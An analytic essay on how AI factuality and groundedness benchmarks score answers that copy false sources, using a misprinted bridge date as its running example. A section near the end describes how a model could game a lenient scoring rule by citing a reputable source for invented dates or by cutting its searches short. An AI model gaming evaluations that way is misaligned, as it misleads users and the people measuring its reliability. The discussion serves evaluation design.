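In FACTS Grounding, each prompt contains a document, a request about it, and an instruction to use nothing else. Two judge models decide whether the prompt supports every claim in the reply that needs support. They also fail replies that avoid the request, such as a summary of the pros and cons of wind power that mentions hardly any of them. Nobody checks whether the document is true, so a reply that copies the misprint passes and one that answers 1913 from memory fails.

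The verdict on a model that ignores a correction notice is harder to predict. The prompt contains both the entry, which supports 1931, and the notice, which contradicts it. A careful judge should fail the answer, but the judges often err. When Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 replies, using the revised grading prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human rating 76 percent of the time and GPT-5 72 percent.

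The overall FACTS score is the average of four tests, including Grounding and Search. The 1931 answer would raise a model's overall score through one test and lower it through another. Grounding and Search also rank models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 74.2 percent on Grounding and 63.9 on Search, while o3 got 36.2 and 74.8. Most of that difference presumably has nothing to do with misprints, since the tasks differ in many ways, but the overall average doesn't show it.

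The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard in which models summarise short passages and a detector flags anything the passage doesn't support. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the leaderboard and a set of summaries labelled by human annotators. The annotators call material "benign" if it is missing from the article but supported by world knowledge, and "unwanted" if it is contradictory or unsupported. A summary of the misprinted entry that gives the year as 1913 fits both descriptions, because the year is correct but contradicts the passage. Automatic judges may also penalise models for adding true information. In testing, the paper's improved judge classed 34 of 84 benign summaries as inconsistent with the article.

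Evaluators still define faithfulness this way. *GRACE* (2026) applies the idea to individual steps in a model's reasoning, counting a step as unfaithful if it contradicts the supplied references or introduces a claim they don't support. Suppose a model reasons, "The company that built this bridge closed in 1920, so 1931 looks like a misprint for 1913." If the references don't mention the closure, the step is unfaithful, even though a careful reader might catch the error this way.

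*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) is stricter about lucky truths. It pairs each question with one context that contains the key information and one that doesn't, and a faithful model should answer when given the first and abstain when given the second. A correct answer without sufficient context suggests that the model may be relying on its own knowledge. The scheme sorts replies into abstentions, correct answers and wrong answers, and defines a wrong answer as one that doesn't match the true answer and lacks enough support in the context. The copied misprint doesn't match the true answer but has plenty of support in the context, so it fits none of the three categories.

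Tests that ignore whether the document is true have a good defence, but only if the person who receives the answer knows the model was told to answer only from the document. In that case, "1931" arguably means "according to the document, 1931", which is true. But operators often put such instructions in a system prompt that users can't see.

### Rewarding fidelity to false documents

Most groundedness tests use ordinary documents, where any falsehoods are accidental, but *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) inserts them deliberately. For each of about 1,000 multiple-choice school science questions, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic. The tested models had to answer "using only the information provided in the context", and the researchers counted the false answer as correct.

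GPT-4o got 96.3 percent of the questions right without any document. When given the false documents, it chose the answer the documents supported only 47.5 percent of the time. People who tried a sample scored 95 percent, so the answers weren't hard to find. Ming and colleagues describe the difference as a gap in faithfulness. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that FaithEval requires answers to be consistent with the context, even if they are inaccurate.

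FaithEval's false documents aren't much like the misprinted reference work, because nearly every adult has good reason to reject a text that describes wood as magnetic, while hardly anyone has a reason to reject 1931 as the year a minor bridge opened. The closest version of the bridge case is the one where the model defers to the source over its own answer, but in FaithEval the model's own answer is usually right. A high score shows that a model can follow an instruction to set its knowledge aside, not that it would be right to do so for a user who wants the truth.

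FaithEval has two other tasks that reward more caution. In 2,400 problems, the context is relevant but lacks the answer, and the model should reply "unknown". In another 1,500, documents disagree, and the model should reply "conflict". The GPT-4 models averaged about 89 percent at spotting conflicts, and the small Phi-3 models about 6 percent. When the researchers added the instruction about conflicts to problems that had none, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 90 to 85 percent.

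A correction notice differs from other conflicts because it also shows which date to believe. For the entry with the notice, the best answer is 1913, so an evaluator who mechanically applied the "conflict" rule would mark it wrong.

*Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of models, uses FaithEval but lists only the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks, leaving out the one that rewards answers that follow false documents. It connects the two listed tasks to the needs of lawyers who work with incomplete or contradictory case materials. It may leave out the third simply because that task is multiple-choice, while the other two have free-form answers.

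Other researchers accept FaithEval's standard and try to raise the scores. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) says that a model makes an "over-confidence error" when it insists on its own knowledge and ignores the facts in the context. Its method has the model write out what it already knows, compare this with the document and reason about any differences. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on FaithEval's false documents from 63.3 to 79.8 percent. Without a document, the same model scored only 7.6 percent, because the answer key marks true answers wrong.

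Zhang and colleagues also criticise earlier methods for making models adopt retrieved claims without checking whether they are correct. The criticism is fair, but their FaithEval score can't show that their own method does better, because a model that properly checked the claims and acted on the result would reject most of them and score lower.

### The six cases side by side

The table applies each kind of evaluation to the six bridge cases. Some tests need a document, so where the model had nothing to go on, the table assumes a document about the bridge that gave no date. The bridge cases don't put the model under pressure to lie, as MASK's own examples do, so the table uses only MASK's comparison between statement and belief.

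| Case | Short-answer key | MASK's comparison | FACTS Grounding | FaithEval's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relay (says 1913) | Correct | Honest if it believes 1913 | Pass | Correct |
| Well-sourced falsehood (says 1931) | Incorrect | Honest if it believes 1931 | Pass | Correct |
| Ignored warning (says 1931) | Incorrect | Honest if it believes 1931 | Should fail, but depends on the judges | Incorrect; the expected reply is "conflict" |
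| Unsupported falsehood (says 1931) | Incorrect | No lie if it has no consistent belief | Fail | Incorrect; the expected reply is "unknown" |
| Lucky truth (says 1913) | Correct | No lie if it has no consistent belief | Fail | Incorrect; the expected reply is "unknown" |
| Deference (says 1931) | Incorrect | A lie if the evaluator elicits the belief without the entry, honest if with it | Pass | Correct |

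An evaluator who has only the document can't distinguish the copied misprint from a true relay. MASK's comparison doesn't reliably separate the copied misprint from the ignored warning, since a model can sincerely believe a date it should have doubted. FaithEval's rules separate these two cases, but only by treating the misprint as the right answer.

### A list of errors that leaves out false sources

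An evaluator could look for the part of the system that went wrong instead of scoring the model's answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 types of error in systems that search a collection of documents before answering, grouped by stage: splitting documents into passages, retrieving passages, ranking them, and writing the answer.

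None of the 16 covers a document that is false. The researchers deliberately exclude "faults in the corpus" and adversarial inputs because they are interested in errors that arise within the system. That is reasonable for engineers who want to repair a search tool, but a team that sorted all of its wrong answers with this list would have no category for the copied misprint.

The list does include "parametric overreliance", where a model uses its own knowledge instead of the retrieved documents. Leung et al. note that this knowledge may be factual. A model that rejected the misprint and answered 1913 from memory could therefore be counted as making one of the listed errors, while a model that copied the misprint would not.

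The list is more helpful with the correction notice. If the system splits the reference work into short passages, the 1931 entry and the notice might end up in different passages. The search might then find the entry but miss the notice, or find both but rank the notice too low to pass on to the model. Either way, the model wouldn't have ignored the notice, because it never received it. Someone who had only the final answer could easily blame the model for a fault in the search.

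### Calling accuracy honesty

A laboratory's claim that a model has become more honest may rest on any of these comparisons. Ren and colleagues point to a model card that Anthropic published in 2023, which described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models were "providing accurate and factual information". By that standard, the 1931 answer is dishonest even if the model gives it sincerely. A laboratory could also improve its honesty results just by training a model that knows more dates. Ren and colleagues call this kind of confusion "safetywashing", which means presenting greater ability as greater safety.

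Google's FACTS and SimpleQA Verified papers avoid this by saying that their tests measure factuality. An evaluator who gives the copied misprint a low factuality score is correctly reporting that the answer was false, not accusing the model of anything.

Some of the confusion goes back to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced in 2021 to test whether models repeat falsehoods common in human writing, such as popular superstitions. At first, larger models did worse because they repeated misconceptions more often. Even larger models later reversed that trend, and Haas and colleagues now count TruthfulQA among the tests that are too easy to be useful for comparing leading models.

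The falsehoods in TruthfulQA are widespread but, unlike the misprint, don't appear in good reference works. A model could therefore score very well on TruthfulQA by trusting reference works over popular opinion, and the same trust would lead it to repeat the misprint.

### When the answer key is wrong

So far the evaluator has had the right date. But whoever writes an answer key also has to look things up, and might use the same misprinted reference work. The key then gives 1931, and a model that correctly answers 1913 loses a point.

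The safeguards against this are useful but limited. Every question in the original SimpleQA had at least two supporting web pages, found by different people. This protects against a typing error on one website, but not against two websites that copied the same wrong date from one book. For MASK, two language models supplied the true value, and a person searched the web only if they disagreed. If both models had learned the same misprint, no one would have done that search, although the lead researchers also reviewed nearly every example. For FACTS Parametric, three people checked each answer and were told not to rely only on the page supplied with it. They would have rejected 1931 if they had found a reliable source that contradicted it, but they would probably have accepted it if the 1913 newspaper isn't online.

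Haas and colleagues audited the 1,218 SimpleQA questions that were left after they removed duplicates and balanced the topics. They compared the answer key with the original web pages and with the answers of models that could search the web. They removed 145 questions (about 12 percent), 101 because they were clearly ambiguous or their sources pointed to different answers, and 44 because the sources gave numbers more than 5 percent away from the key.

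Not all of those 145 keys were wrong, since an ambiguous question can have a defensible answer. The 145 also exclude bad keys that the researchers corrected while keeping the questions. They also replaced many exact numbers with acceptable ranges. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the revised key allows anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. Over these steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 percent, although the model had not changed. Part of that increase may have come from removing difficult questions, but the rest came from accepting answers that the old key had marked wrong.

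Developers often make a test harder by keeping the questions that current models get wrong. This can raise the share of false keys, because a model will usually be marked wrong on a question whose key is false. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 keys are false, and that a panel of models fails 20 percent of the questions with sound keys but 90 percent of those with false ones. The developers keep 196 questions with sound keys and 18 with false ones, so the share of false keys rises from 2 percent to more than 8 percent. FACTS Parametric selected questions in this way but had people check the answers afterwards, which is the right order. Haas and his co-authors did most of their selection before the audit, but removed a last 73 easy questions after it.

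If the answer key wrongly lists 1931, a short-answer test would reward a model that copied the misprint or made up the same date, and penalise one that repeated the correct date from its source. MASK's accuracy score would be wrong in the same way, but its honesty score wouldn't change, because it compares the model's statement only with the model's own belief. FACTS Grounding has no list of true answers, so it can't have this problem.

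Like the librarian, the evaluator who marks 1913 wrong has relied on a good source and may well have an excuse. But a disagreement with a strong model gives her some reason to check the answer key, and a stronger one as models improve. Suppose 1 percent of her answer keys are wrong and her errors are independent of the model's. The key is then wrong in roughly one disagreement in twelve if the model errs 10 percent of the time, and in about half of them if the model errs 1 percent of the time.

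## Violation, excused error or compliance: comparing the scoring rules

Suppose an evaluator asks three models 1,000 questions each about when bridges opened, and the models answer every question. She has a correct answer key and can see which documents each model used.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced truths | 980 | 980 | 960 |
| Lucky truths | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Well-sourced falsehoods | 20 | 10 | 0 |
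| Unsupported falsehoods | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total true** | 980 | 980 | 985 |
| **Total known** | 980 | 980 | 960 |
| **Total well grounded** | 1,000 | 990 | 960 |

The total of known claims assumes that a model knows a correct date if it took the date from a good source.

Model C has the most true answers, although it made up 40 of its dates. 25 of them were right by luck. If just 15 had been right, C would have had 975 true answers and come last.

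Counting known claims puts C last but ties A with B, even though B made up ten dates and A made up none. It also gives a claim that is true by luck the same zero as a false one, so the total doesn't show that C misled the fewest people. Counting well-grounded claims ranks the models by how they handled their evidence, but it gives A full marks for answers that include 20 wrong years.

The evaluator could instead split violations of the knowledge norm into excused and unexcused ones. A would then have 20 excused violations, B ten of each kind, and C 40 unexcused ones, 15 of them false. This shows that A and B misled the same number of people, but of the two only B made anything up.

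Even these columns compare the models fairly only if the models had the same documents. About 2 percent of the dates that A relayed were misprints, compared with 1 percent for B and none for C. If each model used a different reference work, some of the difference between them is due to the publishers' errors.

### Penalising every falsehood

The best argument for scoring the misprint as a violation is that someone who asks for a date needs the right one, and a misprint misleads her as much as an invented date does. If a model loses points for any falsehood, whatever its origin, developers also have a reason to replace poor sources and check a second source.

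The main objection is that A could not distinguish its 20 misprints from its 980 correct entries. If a developer trains A on this score, it seems A can learn only to distrust good sources or stop answering.

Whether that happens depends on the size of the penalty and how often the source is wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target t. It gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that its answer is right, the expected score for answering is

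p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. With a target of 0.99, it costs 99.

Suppose a model is 98 percent confident in a date because its source is right 98 percent of the time. At the lower target, its expected score for answering is 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.80, so the model should answer. At the higher target, the expected score is 0.98 − 0.02 × 99 = −1.00, so the model should abstain or find better evidence.

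The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 points, but the formula gives 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. An evaluator who copied the 2 would be repeating a misprint from a good source, though they could have caught it with a quick calculation.

Here is how the three models do with a target of 0.9.

| | Score for its actual answers | Score if it abstained when it had no source |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 980 − 20 × 9 = 800 | 800 |
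| Model B | 980 − 20 × 9 = 800 | 980 − 10 × 9 = 890 |
| Model C | 985 − 15 × 9 = 850 | 960 |

C still beats A, and A still ties with B, so the rule is no better than a count of truths at showing how each model got its answers. But B would gain 90 points and C 110 by admitting ignorance instead of making up dates, while A would lose all 800 of its points if it stopped relaying its source. So a developer can penalise every error, including copied misprints, without discouraging a model from relaying good sources.

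At a target of 0.99, A scores −1,000 and would do better to say nothing. That is the right result if its users need to be 99 percent sure. They could give A a better source. With a reference work that is right 999 times in 1,000, A would average 0.90 points per answer even at this target.

This defence of penalties assumes that misprints are as rare in training as they are in use. Suppose the developer keeps only difficult questions, which include all 20 of A's misprints but only 100 of its 980 correct entries. The source is right on 83 percent of these questions, and at a target of 0.9, repeating its answers loses two-thirds of a point on average, so the model would learn to distrust a source that is right 98 percent of the time in use.

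The model also has to be told the target, and few tests state it. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and his co-authors examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tries out "open rubrics", which state the scoring in the question. The researchers tested four models on SimpleQA with a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent.

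Under ordinary scoring, the method lowered every model's results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 percent. When the question stated a penalty of one point for errors, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models also improved. Without the method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

Those models answered when they should have abstained, which is a fault of B and C but not of A. Having a model answer twice also wouldn't catch a misprint, because it would read the same entry and give 1931 both times.

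### Giving credit for good grounds

The best argument for counting the misprint as compliant is that the model is then scored on what it can control. If the publisher corrected its 20 misprints, A's count of truths would rise from 980 to 1,000 although A hadn't changed, while its count of well-grounded claims would stay the same. An engineer checking whether an update improved the model therefore has good reason to prefer the count of well-grounded claims.

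*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule like this to research systems in which several AI agents search the web, pass notes to each other and write a report with citations. The paper checks each agent's sentences only against the material that agent received, so inherited mistakes don't count against it. An agent makes an error if it adds something its material doesn't support or loses track of the citations. If one agent faithfully summarises the misprinted entry and another copies 1931 from the summary into the report, neither has made an error.

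The method locates faults that a check of the final report would miss. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7 percent of the errors in final reports began with the agent that assembles the report. Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes, with errors in as few as 0.9 percent of sentences in another system. The AI-Q agent that summarised several documents together made mistakes in 62 percent of sentences.

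The main objection is that false sources then go unrecorded. A has a perfect score, so its developer has no reason to look for a better reference work, and a customer has no warning that one answer in 50 is wrong.

Defenders can reply by requiring better grounds where more is at stake. If a second source was one search away and the date mattered, A's grounds weren't good enough and it should lose the point. That would deal with the misprints A could have caught, but not the rest, which a customer would still want to know about. The evaluator could publish the number of true claims beside the number of well-grounded ones, but the two totals wouldn't show how many claims were both. A model with 960 well-grounded claims and 985 true ones could have no well-sourced falsehoods, like C, or 15 of them and 40 lucky truths.

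### Keeping source errors in their own column

An excuse column avoids that ambiguity, because the evaluator records both that the answer was false and that the model handled its evidence well. If models can't have excuses, she can call the column "source errors" instead. The more serious objection is that someone has to decide which errors belong in the column.

Several recent proposals would help with parts of that decision. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) asks evaluators to state what counts as the truth for the task, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. The date 1931 is correct if the document counts as the truth, but false if the facts about the bridge do. In the second case, the evaluator's description of what the model could see shows whether it had access to the right date. This makes the disagreement between the scoring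 rules explicit, though it doesn't tell the evaluator which standard of truth to choose.

*DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) records where each reference answer came from, so that other people can check whether the model or the reference answer is wrong. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) lists, among other faults, overlooking conflicting sources and relying too much on one source. Errors of this kind shouldn't count as excused, even if the one source was good.

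*DRNOISE* (2026) separates errors that a false source causes from errors a model would make without it. Each of its 100 tasks has two sets of records from which an agent can work out the answer. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent attempts the task once with only the true records and background documents, and once with an added document, such as a trade-publication review that names the wrong supplier.

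The four models that did well without the false document lost between 66 and 88 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added it. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 82 to 16 percent. On tasks it had got right without the document, it gave the planted answer 80 percent of the time.

The false document caused these errors, but that doesn't excuse them. The true records were still available, and the agents often found some of them but adopted the false summary anyway. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar. Models consistently recognised the researchers' misleading documents as misleading when checking them directly, but research agents still adopted conclusions from such documents. An evaluator who excused every error that came from a false source would be far too generous.

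### Testing an excuse with pairs of questions

If an excuse requires a model to manifest a good disposition, the evaluator has to find out whether the model would have copied any document. She can do this by repeating the question with one thing changed.

| Change | A model that handles sources well | A model that copies anything |
|---|---|---|
| The entry comes from a source with a poor record | Declines, hedges or checks | Says 1931 |
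| The text includes a notice correcting the year to 1913 | Says 1913 | Says 1931 |
| The text includes a notice correcting the bridge's length | Says 1931 | Says 1931 |
| After the answer, the user produces the 1913 newspaper | Corrects the year to 1913 | May also correct it |

The notice about the bridge's length is a control to detect models that drop the date whenever the word "correction" appears, regardless of what the notice corrects.

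#### Changing the source's record

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on cases where two sources disagree and the model can see how often each has been right before. They then swapped the two track records and changed nothing else. GPT-6 Sol's choices reversed completely, a shift of 100 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.7's shifted by 33 points and GPT-5.4's by only 6. Yet when asked which source had the better record, all three models answered correctly at least 98 percent of the time.

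An evaluator therefore can't infer that a model has a good disposition just because it recognises a good source. She has to check whether the source's record affects the model's answer. The researchers didn't specify which report a model should choose when two conflict, but if the reports differ only in their sources' records, it is hard to see why a careful reader would ignore those records.

A test of this kind measures only one part of the skill. GPT-5.4's responses shifted by 70 points depending on whether reports rested on independent evidence, while GPT-6 Sol's barely shifted. The results also depend on instructions. When Zhang and colleagues gave two Qwen models an explicit principle for weighing evidence, the models' sensitivity to reliability was 39 and 47 points higher than when the same evidence was set out in a structured record. Evaluators should therefore run the pairs with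 the instructions the model will have in use.

A simpler method is to state how reliable one source is and vary the number. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, told the model that a source had chosen a particular wrong option, and measured how often it switched to that option.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
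|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Of the models, Gemma switched most often when the source was said to be good, so it looks worst in the last column. But it also has the best claim to an excuse, because it almost never followed the bad source. Qwen followed the bad source as often as the good one. GPT-5.4 mostly kept its own answer whatever the source's record. This kept it from repeating falsehoods here, but would be a fault if the source were right and the model wrong. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so they might do better in ordinary use.

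Other experiments also give mixed results. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a false claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose. But the two models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) moved towards a source's answer even when the prompt said that the source was never right, which would lead a reader who believed it to rule that answer out.

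#### Adding a correction

Evaluators can use real corrections instead of inventing them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) explains that the European Union publishes corrections to its laws without changing the original publication, and that the RFC Editor does much the same for Internet standards. An evaluator could give a model the original text alone, then the text with its official correction, and ask the same question both times. These pairs are realistic because a collection that holds only the text as first published won't contain the correction.

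If the model gives the corrected answer even without the correction, it may have learned that answer in training, and the evaluator can't use the pair to judge how the model treats notices. She should set such pairs aside and not count them as passes.

#### Revealing the error afterwards

A grading prompt in *Features as Rewards* (2026) suggests a way to score a model's response when someone flags a mistake. The model can maintain its claim, retract it without offering another, or correct it with a new value. If a user shows the model the 1913 newspaper, it should correct the claim. If a user merely says "That's wrong" about a date that is right, the model should maintain it, or at least not replace it with another year. The second case is needed because a model that gives in to every complaint would pass the first.

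The evaluator should also ask again later in the conversation. *Lost with a Map* (2026) measured how much eight models relied on an old value and on its replacement. Just after the change, all eight relied more on the new value. Four turns later, four relied more on the old value and the other four showed no clear difference. A model might correct the date to 1913 and then use 1931 again when the user asks how old the bridge is.

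This test is the weakest evidence for an excuse, because a model or a person can politely correct a date they invented. It is more useful for finding models that don't deserve the benefit of the doubt than for clearing those that do.

The evaluator should also test correct answers. If A copies anything it reads, its 980 correct dates came from the same bad habit as its 20 misprints, and it was lucky that most of its documents were accurate. Testing a random sample of all its answers would reveal this.

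### Citing a good source for anything

If a scoring rule penalizes excused errors less than other errors, a model can improve its score by making its errors look excused. The easiest way is to cite a reputable source for a date it made up.

Suppose the evaluator uses a target of 0.9 but doesn't penalise a wrong answer if the model cites a good source for it. When Model C makes up a date, it is right 25 times in 40, or 62.5 percent of the time. Without a citation, each guess averages 0.625 − 0.375 × 9 = −2.75 points, so C should abstain. With a false citation that the evaluator accepts, each guess averages 0.625 points. C would still gain from inventing dates unless the evaluator exposed the false citation in at least 19 percent of its wrong answers.

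Graders may be easy to fool, particularly if they are language models. Ravikiran and Vohra found that models gave up a correct answer 41.1 percent of the time when the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a subject expert, but only 12.5 percent of the time when it attributed the wrong answer to most people. The models had no evidence that the expert existed. Schuster and colleagues found that models prefer information with a named source to the same kind of information without one. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones and relied about twice as much on popularity.

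An evaluator can make false citations harder by keeping her own log of what the model retrieved. She should accept a source only if the model opened it before answering and the passage gives the date as 1931. That would stop C from inventing a citation. C could still search until it found a respectable page that matched its guess, but the log would include those searches and any pages with a different date that C passed over.

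A model might game the column more subtly by learning to stop searching as soon as it has one good source, because it is more likely to have an excuse if it hasn't seen a correction. To discourage this, the evaluator has to treat skipping an easy check as a fault even when nobody knows whether the check would have helped. Developers could also game the column by publishing an accuracy figure that leaves out source errors and deciding for themselves which errors count as source errors.

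### What the grading costs

Counting true answers against a key takes little work. To fill in the excuse column, the evaluator has to look at how each model reached its wrong answers, but there are only 55 of those across the three models. If she makes three changes to each of A's 20 questions and runs each version ten times, she has 600 more answers to grade.

Lucky truths take more work to find, because they are scattered among the correct answers. If she inspects a random 100 of C's 985 true answers, she has about a 7 percent chance of finding none of the 25 lucky ones. To count known claims exactly, she would have to inspect every true answer, so the simple verdict of "violation" takes more work to apply in full.

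The grading will also contain mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 sentences, with a third person settling disagreements, and their automatic method chose the same label 76 percent of the time. Grading is easier in MASK, where Ren and colleagues found that automatic verdicts matched human ones in 86.4 percent of 150 examples.

If a grader correctly sorts 76 percent of errors into excused and unexcused, it would label about 15 of A's 20 excused errors as excused and five as unexcused. It would still label about ten of B's errors as excused and ten as unexcused. The gap in unexcused errors between the two models would shrink from ten to five, which could easily be chance. If only a small number of errors matter, it would be worth paying people to check them.

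### Training, public comparisons and incident reviews

Kalai and his co-authors point out in their 2026 paper that the harm an error does depends on where it happens. Making up what an acronym stands for is less harmful than making up how many people a lift can carry. The purpose of the score matters too. The same 20 misprints might call for a penalty in training, a separate column in a published comparison, and a detailed investigation if one of them caused an accident.

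**Training rewards.** A developer who trains on the score should probably penalise excused errors as much as any others. Waiving the penalty would give the model a reason to manufacture excuses and remove its reason to look for better evidence when the stakes are high. With a target of 0.99 and no penalty for source errors, relaying a source that is right 98 percent of the time would earn 0.98 points on average instead of losing 1 point, so the model would gain almost nothing from checking a second source. The developer can more directly teach the model to respect corrections by including documents with correction notices in its training.

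The penalty isn't unfair to the model, since a reward isn't a judgment of blame. But the developer needs realistic documents and a stated target, or the model will learn the wrong lesson about good sources.

People read public comparisons of models for different purposes, so a single total can't serve them all. An archive that will give the model its own carefully checked records should care mostly about unsupported answers, so it should prefer A to B and C. Someone who wants a model to search the open web also needs to know how it behaves when a false page is mixed in with true ones. A table with separate columns for source errors, unsupported falsehoods and lucky truths lets both of them choose, as long as every model had the same documents.

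Kalai and his co-authors concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be, so a test that announces the penalty for wrong answers is less like ordinary use. A comparison of the scoring rules could include some questions with a stated confidence target and some without.

**Incident reviews.** Suppose an engineer relies on the 1931 answer and schedules a safety inspection 18 years too late. The reviewers need to find out what went wrong in this case, which an average over 1,000 answers can't show. They have time to read the whole log, repeat the question with and without the correction, and ask the publisher when it first heard about the misprint. Whether there was an excuse matters most here, because the people involved may face consequences and it would be wrong to punish an operator who took every reasonable precaution.

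Hirsch and colleagues' method for tracing a sentence back through a system would help such a review. However, its choice of supporting text matched that of human annotators for only 75 percent of the relevant sentences, so a person should confirm the result. The reviewers would also have to trace the error into the source itself, which the method doesn't do. Even if they excuse everyone, somebody still has to correct the entry and warn the other people who received the wrong date.
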